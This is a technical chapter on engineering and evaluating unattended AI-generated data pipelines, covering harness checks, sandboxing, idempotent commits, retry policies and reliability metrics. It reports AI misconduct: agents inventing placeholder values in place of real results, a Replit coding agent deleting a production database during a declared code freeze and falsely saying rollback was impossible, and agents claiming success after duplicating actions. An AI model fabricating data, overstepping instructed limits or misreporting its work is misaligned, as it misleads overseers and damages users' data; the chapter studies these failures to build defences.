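Models from mid-2026 still sometimes made up output. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the raw data from 20 biology studies and detailed instructions for analysing them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, reproducing 48% of the required results closely enough to preserve their scientific meaning.

Another model, GPT-5.5, read the record of each run and labelled the failures it found. One of its ten labels, "synthetic or placeholder output", meant that the agent had written artificial, empty or formula-based values instead of deriving them from the data. This label was more common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall. That is partly inevitable, because made-up values rarely match the published results.

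The label also covers more than deception. An agent that writes an empty file and openly reports that it could not finish the analysis could receive the same label as one that invents a table of measurements to hide a crash. The comparison combines all 13 models, so it does not show how often the strongest ones invented data. GPT-5.5, the judge, was also one of the models under test, and a judge of this kind can miss well-hidden fabrication.

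## Engineering a pipeline to run unattended

When a pipeline runs unattended, the harness has to detect what an attentive analyst would notice, such as sales figures that are a third too low. No single check can do this, so each step needs safeguards at every stage from the prompt to the final write.

### Before the model writes the program

The environment should be the same on every run. If the harness fixes the versions of Python and its libraries and lists the permitted packages in the prompt, the model is less likely to import a missing one. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes ADP-MA, which builds data pipelines from plain-language task descriptions. On 105 scientific tasks, 11 failures came from repeated attempts to use unavailable packages, and adding a list of approved packages eliminated these failures.

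The prompt should also describe the data. For the sales step, listing the column names would prevent the `KeyError`, and listing the labels in `period` would show that one file uses `FY2025` and the other `FY25`. In the Eurostat experiment, a card with this kind of information raised correctness by 23 points.

A model can miss the relevant fact in a long description. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 34 questions about interpreting scientific results. It answered 41% correctly without help, 56% when a lookup returned a whole reference file, and 91% when the prompt contained only the relevant entry. For tables with more than 30 columns, ADP-MA shortens the column list, giving priority to names that share words with the task. This could drop a column the program needs,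 such as `usd` when the task asks for "total sales in euros".

The output contract should cover the content of the result as well as its format. For the sales step it could be:

```
Print one JSON object with the total for each region.
Unit: euros. Years: FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025, all required.
If a year has no exchange rate, stop with an error.
Do not estimate or fill in missing values.
```

The third line gives the model a permitted way to fail. Without one, a program that cannot compute the required results can still meet the contract with invented numbers, as in the physics experiments in the previous section.

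Every formal requirement on generated code adds a way for the program to fail. ADP-MA, for example, expects the names of generated functions to begin with `stage_`. On the scientific tasks, programs from GPT-4o broke such rules and crashed in 40% of cases, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 32%, and those from DeepSeek-3.2 never crashed. A team should therefore test its requirements with the model it plans to use and drop any that the next step doesn't need.

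### Before the program runs

A static checker can reject a program before it uses any computing time. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for measurement results typed directly into the code. This check can catch the simplest kind of fabrication, but probably not a program that calculates made-up values from a formula.

The harness should enforce the list of approved packages here too. If it installs only packages on the list, an attacker gains nothing by registering a package name that models tend to invent. The prompt should state every rule that the checker enforces. Otherwise the model may break a rule it wasn't given, as it did with the ban on `sys` in the Eurostat experiment.

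### While the program runs

Isolation limits the damage that a bad program can do. The sales program needs read access to two files and write access to one empty folder. It doesn't need a database password or internet access. AutoResearchClaw allows network access while it installs packages and fetches data, then blocks that access before the experiment starts, so a program cannot download finished results. The program also cannot change the code that measures its performance.

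Some research systems run generated code without a security sandbox. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a particle-physics pipeline that does this with the permissions of the local environment. A faulty program could delete any file that the pipeline is allowed to delete.

Time and memory limits stop runaway programs, but they should be based on measured runs. The 300-second limit in the brain-recording study stopped programs that needed only about twice as long. ADP-MA reduces the computation wasted on failures by running each program on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, and then the full table. But a small sample can miss a problem. If the sales file is in date order, the first 10 rows may all come from FY2023, and the join will lose no rows in that test.

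A checkpoint is a saved intermediate result from which the pipeline can resume. If a program saves its fitted statistical model, a misspelt name in the last line doesn't force it to repeat forty minutes of computation. ADP-MA saves the output of each phase and, when a phase fails, goes back to the output of the one before it. The harness should check each result before saving it as a checkpoint, because if the result is wrong, every run resumed from it will start with the same error.

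### After the program finishes

The harness can check a result against the input files without knowing the right answer. For the sales step, it can divide each region's total in euros by its total in dollars. The ratio has to lie between the lowest and highest exchange rates, which are both 0.9 in the example. The program that loses a year gives 180/300, or 0.6, and a program that labels dollars as euros gives 1.0, so both fail the check.

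Somebody has to think of such a check for each task. ADP-MA also applies general rules that need no knowledge of the task and no calls to a model:

| Change during a stage | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | none |
| Increase in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points | none |

In one task, the system had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files of 8,760 hourly readings. The files had no header, so pandas treated the first row of data as column names, and the join that followed multiplied the number of rows by 260. The code produced no error message, but the row-count rule detected the problem in the 100-row sample.

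The join in the sales program reduces six rows to four, a 33% loss that barely triggers a warning. With five years of data, losing one year would remove 20% of the rows and trigger no warning. The rule also has to be applied to the join separately. If the whole program is one stage, its output has two rows, one per region, whether or not a year is missing.

Range checks also catch missing readings that a program has treated as real. Scientific files often mark these with an impossible value such as 9999.99, which ruins any average that includes it. This common error caused 18 failures in Khurana's 105 tasks, until the system's code template began to remove such values.

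Provenance checks establish where a number came from. AutoResearchClaw records every value that its experiments produce and rejects a report whose results section contains any other number. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a similar research system that looks for mock data and hard-coded results after each run and orders a repair if it finds any. These checks address fabrication but can't detect wrong calculations, so the incorrect total of 180, which came from a real run, would pass.

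### How RADAR checks an analysis

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to reduce the silent errors they found when they audited the agent DS-STAR. It breaks an analysis into operations that software can inspect, records what each one does, and rejects those that conflict with the data.

RADAR first catalogues the input files. For each table or document section, it records the structure, some sample content and whether it has inspected all or only part of it. It then selects the files needed for the question and passes the relevant extracts to the agent.

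The agent works with eight types of operation. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe lists the values in a column, Query runs an SQL query, Python runs free-form code, and Answer submits the result. An operation such as Query has to name its input tables and its output. RADAR records the columns and row count of each result so it can compare the next operation with this record.

#### When it rejects a filter

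Suppose the agent is filtering for the last year of sales and writes `WHERE period = 'FY25'`. The sales file contains `FY2025`, so the filter would return nothing. RADAR rejects a filter value only if Probe has produced a complete list of the column's values and the value isn't on it. With only a preview of the file, RADAR cannot reject the query, because `FY25` might occur further down.

Let *d* be the number of distinct non-empty values in the column, *L* the list that Probe returned, and τ the longest list allowed. The list counts as complete if:

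0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

The list must therefore be short enough to show in full, contain no repeats and have exactly as many entries as the column has distinct values. Here it would contain `FY2023`, `FY2024` and `FY2025`. RADAR would reject `FY25` and return those three labels, which the agent can use to correct the query. The rule should rarely reject a valid filter, but it has no effect if the agent never lists the column's values.

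Other rules reject joins that do not specify which rows belong together and column names that appear in none of the inputs. If a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR sends the agent information about the values involved and lets it decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct. RADAR can also ask a model to repair a failed query, but it rejects any repair that changes the data sources. This guards against repairs like the one in the replication study, where an agent fixed a crash by loading the wrong file.

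#### What it achieved

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR and DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested RADAR with one part removed.

| System | Silent errors | Tasks with no result |
|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 84 |
| RADAR | 289 | 24 |
| RADAR without file contents at the start | 409 | not reported |
| RADAR without checks and repair | 377 | not reported |

RADAR reduced silent errors by 29% while delivering more results. Both the checks and the relevant extracts given to the agent at the start were necessary, and the extracts mattered at least as much as the checks.

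The choice of system also mattered more than the choice of model. On a collection of 104 scientific tasks, replacing DS-STAR with RADAR raised the score from 0.48 to 0.72, whereas switching DS-STAR to GPT-5.6 Luna had added 0.05. RADAR cost $1.16 for the whole collection, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR. On the 72 easy tasks of a financial collection, however, replacing DS-STAR with RADAR lowered accuracy from 86% to 81%.

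#### What it still misses

RADAR still made a silent error on 27% of the tasks. It was most effective against faulty transformations, such as bad joins, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results. Scope or selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors. If a task excludes the South and the agent includes it, every value in the query exists in the data, so RADAR has no conflict to detect.

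It could also miss the lost year in the sales example, because the join returns four rows and so does not trigger the rule for empty results. RADAR would record the drop from six rows to four, but the agent would have to recognise it as a problem. In a similar case that Yan and colleagues describe, the agent found the missing year by inspecting the result. The query checks also skip any SQL they do not support, and an agent that does the same work in the Python operation may bypass them.

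### Contracts between stages

In ADP-MA, a planning model writes a contract for each stage before another call generates the code. The contract lists the required input and output columns, their types, the permitted values, and whether the number of rows should fall, rise or stay the same. For the currency conversion in the sales step, the contract would require the number of rows to stay the same, so the drop from six to four would violate it.

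Contracts suit pipelines with a known sequence of stages, and they check free-form Python as well as SQL. But the model has to predict what each stage will do. An exploratory analysis often changes direction in response to the data, and each change needs a new contract. The contract can also be wrong. If the planner misreads the task and expects fewer rows after the join, the faulty program will pass. RADAR avoids this problem because it compares operations with the data itself.

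The evidence for contracts is weaker than for RADAR. Khurana reports that ADP-MA beat simpler published agents on all four test collections, but did not test the system without its contracts. The study did test removing a step in which a model criticised each plan before execution. Without that step, the accuracy of ADP-MA with DeepSeek-3.2 on 100 database questions rose from 61% to 68%. The criticism had led to defensive changes that introduced errors.

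On nearly the same scientific collection, ADP-MA scored 41% with DeepSeek-3.2 and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while RADAR scored 72%. The two systems' models and scoring differ too much to attribute the gap to the type of check.

### Vetted tools in place of free-form scripts

A pipeline can also restrict the model to functions that people have written and tested. The model then chooses which functions to call and in what order. A vetted function for the sales step could look like this:

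```python
def convert_to_euros(totals, rates):
    merged = totals.merge(rates, on="period", how="left",
                          validate="many_to_one")
    missing = merged.loc[merged["eur_per_usd"].isna(), "period"].unique()
    if len(missing) > 0:
        raise ValueError(f"No exchange rate for {list(missing)}")
    merged["eur"] = merged["usd"] * merged["eur_per_usd"]
    return merged
```

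The option `how="left"` keeps every row of sales, and `validate="many_to_one"` stops the program if a year has two exchange rates. On the sales data, the function stops with the error `No exchange rate for ['FY2025']`, which a model can easily act on. The programmer has to think of this problem only once, whereas a model that writes a new script each time might forget it.

Lee and colleagues built a system for the visualisation program ParaView in which the model can only choose from a list of 38 tools for fluid dynamics and topology, so it cannot call a function that does not exist. The tools also translate between file formats. One simulation program stores surface friction as `Cf` and another as `wallShearStress`, so a script written for the first may return an empty or wrong result on the second.

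The model can still choose the wrong analysis, and the tools can have faults. In one test, the model requested a field called `Pressure` that was named `p` in the data, and the tool returned nothing. A change in a new version of ParaView broke another tool. The case for vetted tools rests mainly on reasoning and demonstrations, because Lee and colleagues did not compare the tools with generated scripts on the same tasks.

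The main drawback is inflexibility. If no tool fits a question, a programmer has to write one. Adding four topology tools took about 400 lines of Python and a 60-line reference file, even though ParaView already had the underlying functions.

Hammad and Nojiri combine fixed tools with generated code. A model selects relevant functions from a vetted collection, and a second call writes a program that can use them but may also contain new code. Their pipeline worked with models of about 14 billion parameters, while an earlier version relied on models of about 70 billion. The vetted functions may partly explain why smaller models were enough, but Hammad and Nojiri also divided the work into smaller steps. Fixed tools are probably worth the effort for a calculation that runs every month, while generated code with good checks makes more sense for a question that somebody asks once.

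### Steps that change the outside world

A program that only reads files and calculates can be rerun without harm, but one that writes to a database, sends an email or deletes a file may not be safe to run twice. If the sales step adds its totals to a finance table and then times out, a retry may add them again. If a program crashes while writing a file, the next step may read the half-finished version. Retrying also can't restore data that a program has deleted.

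#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reported that he had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

According to the agent, a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, Fortune (2025) reported. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still describes the loss as permanent.

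The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did. The false statement about the rollback is a reason to test recovery in advance rather than rely on an agent's description of it.

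#### An idempotency key, a staging area and a commit

Results stay in a staging area, a temporary place that nothing else reads, until a single action called a commit makes them official. This and an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request take effect only once, make the sales step safe to retry.

Suppose the step has to add €270 for the North and €216 for the South to a finance table:

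1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates the key `run-118/publish-totals` and stores it.
2. The generated program writes its totals to a staging table. It has no access to the finance table.
3. The harness checks the staged totals.
4. The harness copies them to the finance table in one database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail.

The commit could look like this:

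```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO commits (step_key) VALUES ('run-118/publish-totals');
INSERT INTO finance (region, eur)
    SELECT region, eur FROM staging_run_118;
COMMIT;
```

The database allows each `step_key` only once. If the first request has already taken effect, the second fails at the `commits` table and adds nothing to `finance`. The transaction also prevents partial results, such as a total for the North without one for the South.

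Suppose the first request times out and the harness tries again. The table shows the North's resulting total in the finance table, depending on what happened to the first request.

| First request | Send it again | Look first, then send if nothing is there | Send it again with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Took effect, but the reply was lost | 540 | 270 | 270 |
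| Was delayed and takes effect after the retry | 540 | 540 | 270 |

The program can write to `totals.json.tmp`, and the harness then renames the file to `totals.json` after the checks. On an ordinary file system, renaming happens in a single step, so the next program finds either the old file or the complete new one.

#### How often agents write twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured duplicate actions in 25,930 agent runs with nine models. The agents posted announcements, charged customers and sent emails through simulated services that sometimes failed. Every task in the main experiment included an instruction to do each action exactly once.

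Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the request had taken effect but the reply was lost. They usually checked whether the request had taken effect before deciding whether to repeat it. When the request was delayed, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because it had not yet taken effect when they checked.

Li proved that checking whether a request took effect cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request takes effect, it looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so an agent that always retries lost requests will also retry some delayed ones. Waiting longer before checking helps only if the delays are short. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking acted exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness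 attached keys automatically, agents acted exactly once in 94% of runs, and the average run took a minute and a half.

When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first request had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry.

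Many software libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout by default, and the agent can't see these retries. When only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted idempotency keys, turning on these retries cut the share of runs that acted exactly once from 72% to 50%. A team should therefore check the default settings of every library its pipeline uses to write data.

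#### Choosing the key

The key must stay the same for every retry of one action and differ for every new action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* derives the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the harness recalculated this key for each retry, the key would change when a new window began or when the model reworded an email. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) derives the key from selected input fields and, by default, returns the stored result if the same key appears again within 24 hours. Depending on the fields, it could treat two intentional payments of the same amount on one day as a single payment. A key made from the run and the step, like the one in the sales example, avoids both problems.

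The staged data must also stay the same. If the model wrote a new program after the first commit request, the new totals might differ from the staged ones, and the database could not determine which version was intended. Once the harness has sent a commit, it should retry only that commit.

#### Actions that cannot wait or be undone

Some steps combine several external actions, such as updating a database, reserving computing time and emailing a report. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats such a group as one transaction and handles each action according to whether software can delay or undo it.

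| Type of action | Example | Before the commit | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Writing a local file | Hold it | Discard it |
| Can be undone | Reserving computing time | Do it at once | Cancel the reservation |
| Cannot be undone | Sending an email | Hold it | Never send it |

Atomix was tested on 30 customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model, and a 30% chance of a fault in every tool call. It completed 57% without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects, while six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. A simpler method that restores a saved state and replays the work did about as well, at 53%, but it cannot recall a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and held back all 500 invalid ones. This depends on developers classifying each action correctly, because an email listed as reversible would go out at once.

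Similarly, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has an agent change a shadow copy of the local data and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the commit. Such protection is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### A retry policy

The policy below is based on evidence about when repair loops stall. It allows six programs per step, with three fresh starts and one repair for each. A fresh start leaves out the failed code but keeps any facts the harness has collected about the data. If a service is temporarily unavailable, the harness waits and reruns the same program instead of requesting a new one from the model. Only `publish` can change anything outside the sandbox.

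When the policy stops retrying, the harness should write the report from its own records rather than the agent's account. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. A useful report contains the last program and its error, the failed checks, the location of the staged files, and whether a commit took effect, failed or has an unknown outcome.

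```
run_step(task, run_id):
    key = run_id + "/" + task.name            # the same for every attempt
    if key is in the commit log: return the recorded result
    facts = column names and types of the input files
    log = empty list

    repeat 3 times:
        program = write_program(task, facts)  # no failed code in the prompt
        for attempt in [first, repair]:
            result = execute(program)
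            add program and result to log
            if result passed: return publish(key, result.files, log)
            if result needs a person: return report("blocked", log)
            facts = facts + inspect_data(result.error)
            if attempt is first:
                program = repair(task, facts, program, result.error)
    return report("no valid result", log)

execute(program):
    if the static check fails: return its message
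    for delay in [0, 2, 4] seconds:
        wait for delay plus jitter
        run program in a new sandbox with an empty staging area
        if there was no temporary fault: leave this loop
    if the temporary fault remains, or access is denied:
        return "needs a person"
    if the program failed: return its error
    return the result of the contract, row, range and provenance checks

publish(key, files, log):
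    for delay in [0, 2, 4, 8] seconds:
        wait for delay plus jitter
        reply = commit(key, files)            # same key, same files
        if reply is "done" or "already done": return success
        if reply is "refused": return report("refused", log)
    return report("outcome unknown, retry only with this key", log)
```

In the sales example, the first program might use the right column names but lose FY2025 in the join. Its result then fails the exchange-rate check with a ratio of 0.6. The harness lists the year labels in both files, and the repaired program changes `FY25` to `FY2025` and passes. If the reply to the first commit is lost, the second commit returns "already done", and the finance table contains €270 for the North.

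## Measuring whether a pipeline is reliable enough

A pipeline's final result is normally correct only if every step is correct, so small failure rates compound quickly. Suppose each program in a 20-step pipeline has a 5% chance of crashing and, if it doesn't crash, a 2% chance of making a silent error. Each program gives a correct result with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, and all 20 do so with probability 0.931^20, or about 24%.

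| Outcome of a run | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stops because a step never ran | 64.2% | 0.2% |
| Finishes with at least one silent error | 11.9% | 33.2% |
| Finishes correctly | 23.9% | 66.6% |

With three attempts, the chance that a step never runs falls to 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. The share of correct runs rises to about 67%, and nearly all the remaining failures are silent. The number of wrong results also almost triples, because many more runs reach the end. A fourth attempt would change almost nothing, but halving the silent error rate to 1% would raise the share of correct runs to 82%. For 95% of runs to be correct, the silent error rate would have to fall to about 0.24% per step.

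The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that attempts at the same step do too, and that a program written after a crash is as likely to be right as any other. Real failures are often related. If 1% of steps crash every time because a file is missing, and random crashes make up the rest of the 5% crash rate, three attempts leave 18% of runs unfinished and only 55% correct. Related errors can also make the formula underestimate the share of correct runs. In the extreme case where all the silent errors fell in the same 2% of runs, nearly 98% of runs would be correct. The formula is useful for planning, but only testing the whole pipeline can show how often the pipeline works.

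### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A pipeline that runs every night has to work every night. Pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts, whereas a stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. Researchers estimate it in the same way as pass@k, from *c* successes in *n* runs of each task, but count the selections of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

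*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the example of a task that succeeds in three of five runs. Any three of those runs include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible sets of three runs consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%.

The two measures can rank models differently. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave frontier models eight independent runs at each of its tasks.

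| Model | One run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash does much worse than GPT-6 Astra in a single run, but it succeeds in all eight runs on more tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 69% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all eight runs only 5% of the time. It does far better because it almost always solves many of the tasks. Because tasks differ in difficulty, retries help less and repeated success is more common than if every task were equally hard.

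In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, 20 times and checked the final state of the databases. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of individual attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. The smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once, but only 11% every time.

Which model is better depends on whether anyone can check the attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For this work, a team that can test several candidate programs would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while an unattended pipeline with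 no way to tell which answer is right would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

#### Consistency in scientific computing

Geng, Huang and colleagues (September 2026), in *ScienceIDE*, tested fifteen models on 85 hard tasks from software that simulates stars, plasmas and oceans. Agents had an hour to repair faulty code or rebuild a missing part, and their results had to agree with a private reference. Among the fourteen models that attempted every task at least three times, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure in 28.0% of model-task pairs. The outcome varied on 33 of the 85 tasks for Gemini and 29 for Kimi, but on only 8 for GPT-6 Astra.

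Consistent results can still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63.1%, so it must have failed nearly a third of the tasks every time. On one of these tasks, it changed the same logarithm in all three attempts, in a part of the program unrelated to the fault.

GPT-6 Astra has the widest gap between the two measures in the auditing table, yet its outcomes varied little in ScienceIDE. Consistency evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so a team has to measure it on its own work. The multi-stage analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) are closer to a data pipeline. In one group of 48, GPT-6 Astra made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 35% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 29%.

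Better checking may improve consistency. Hamdi and colleagues tested models on 17 programming tasks in structural mechanics. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, pass^3 rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. The best result, 88.8%, came from a design in which one agent wrote the program and a second, which could not see the source code, tested it. That design used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and neither was tested alone in the same harness, so the stronger models may explain part of the gain. Separating the roles still has a good rationale, because in 28.5% of 249 failed submissions, the agent's own tests contained the same error as its program.

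#### Measures beyond repeated success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of violations. It measures outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate.

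One study tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even though accuracy rose considerably. Many models handled tool faults well but still gave different results when the same instruction was reworded. A pipeline test should therefore include reworded prompts as well as exact repeats. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in the study.

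### How much testing a claim needs

No number of successful tests can show that a pipeline never fails. If it fails with probability ε and the runs are independent, all *n* test runs succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 runs without a failure, ε is just under 1%. A pipeline that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

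| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean runs are weak grounds for letting an agent act without approval. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion clean runs.

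A failure during testing does not rule out a claim of reliability, but it increases the number of runs needed to support it. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. In one of its examples, an agent needs a success rate of 85%, but after 50 runs the confidence interval starts at 79%. This result is inconclusive, so the right response is to do more runs.

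The 300-run result is easy to overstate in several ways:

- The runs have to be correct. If nobody checks the answers, 300 runs without a crash support a claim about crashes and leave the silent error rate unknown.
- The runs have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks are not equivalent to 300 different tasks. If repeats of a task always had the same outcome, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, which leaves a failure rate of 9.5% possible.
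- The tasks have to resemble the real work. Tests on clean sales files say little about files with missing years.
- The claim covers whatever made up one run. If 300 tests show that a single step fails less than 1% of the time, a pipeline of 20 such steps could still fail 18% of the time.
- The conditions have to match. Tests in which a person approved each action do not measure how often the pipeline fails without that person, and a new model or prompt requires new tests.

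### How measurements go wrong

#### An incomplete output contract

Necula ran the Eurostat experiment twice because the first output contract left out two rules that the scoring program enforced: which key should hold the country code in a ranking, and whether units should be written as codes or words. Claude Sonnet 5 reasonably labelled Romania with `"geo": "RO"`, but the scoring program accepted only the key `"code"`, so it rejected rankings with the right countries and numbers.

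Correctness in the repair condition rose from 53.3% with the incomplete contract to 76.7% with the complete one. The two experiments ran on consecutive days, so other differences could have contributed. But when Necula rescored the original answers with a rule that accepted any key, correctness rose to 74.4%, so most of the increase came from the scoring.

The missing rules also made the advantage of repair over a single attempt look much smaller than it was, because they lowered the score for a single attempt with metadata by only 6.7 points. The advantage was not statistically significant until the second experiment.

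Such faults also occur in widely used tests. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instructions did not say so. Repairing the tasks raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Before attributing failures to the model, a team should read a sample of the rejected outputs and run a known correct solution through the scoring program.

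#### Infrastructure faults

If the sandbox fails to start, counting the run as a wrong answer understates the model's ability, but dropping the run can also distort the result. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested two models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%. The range would be much wider if more runs were missing.

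Faulty records can make an infrastructure fault look like a success. In *Mingbird* (2026), a study of agents based on small models, one harness lost its connection to the model in eight runs and recorded all eight as completed.

Researchers also classify timeouts differently. Geng and colleagues count them as failures, while *KISS* (2026), a study of agents in earth science, lists them as infrastructure constraints. Either classification can be right, depending on what caused the timeout. *InfraBench* (2026) has a clear rule for most cases. Faults before the agent starts lead to a new, unscored attempt. Once the agent has started, timeouts and any damage it causes count against it.

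An evaluation should publish two rates. One excludes infrastructure faults and describes the model. The other includes them and describes the service users get, since a database fault can also leave them without a report. The evaluation should also give the number of scored runs beside the number planned, as in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which scored 2,062 of 2,073 runs in one set of experiments.

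#### Hidden retries

A pipeline with a 99% success rate can be one whose first programs nearly always run, or one that usually needs several attempts. If each program has an 80% chance of running and attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. If a library update then lowers the chance per attempt to 60%, the success rate within three attempts falls only to 93.6%. A team that tracks only the final rate could easily overlook the change, although the average number of attempts has risen from 1.24 to 1.56.

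Retries can also affect a result before it is calculated. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), automatic retries handle temporary infrastructure failures before the main figures are counted. This is reasonable if the report explains it. Repeating a run because its answer was wrong is not reasonable, because a pipeline in real use has no answer key to trigger such a retry. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) allows a rerun after an infrastructure fault only if the agent had not yet produced an answer, and never because the answer was wrong.

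### What to report

The template below keeps execution, correctness and retries separate. The last column fills it in for the repair condition of the Eurostat experiment.

| Measure | Calculation | Eurostat example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution at the first attempt | First programs that ran and returned valid output / all runs | 70 of 90 (77.8%) |
| Execution within the budget | Runs that returned valid output / all runs | 90 of 90 (100%) |
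| Correctness within the budget | Correct results / all runs | 69 of 90 (76.7%) |
| Silent errors among delivered results | Wrong results / delivered results | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Attempts used | Programs written / all runs | 1.23, with a limit of 3 |
| Cost | Total cost / all runs | About $0.02, averaged over all four conditions |
| Variation between runs | Tasks correct in every run / all tasks | Can be calculated from the published records |

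For a multi-step pipeline, the first and fifth measures are most useful for each step, and the others for the whole pipeline. The report should also give the model version, the date, the time limits, the number of different tasks and the rules for infrastructure faults. Cost per correct result is worth adding, because a cheap pipeline that is often wrong may cost more per usable answer.

An average can hide variation between runs. The overall success rate of Khurana's data-pipeline system stayed within 4 percentage points across runs, even though the outcome changed on 22% of tasks. In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the score from a single run on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. An apparent improvement of two or three points after a prompt change may therefore be chance.

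*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing. Otherwise, a team could choose minimums to fit the results. It also recommends not combining the measures into one score, where a high execution rate could offset a high rate of silent errors.

### Choosing an acceptable rate

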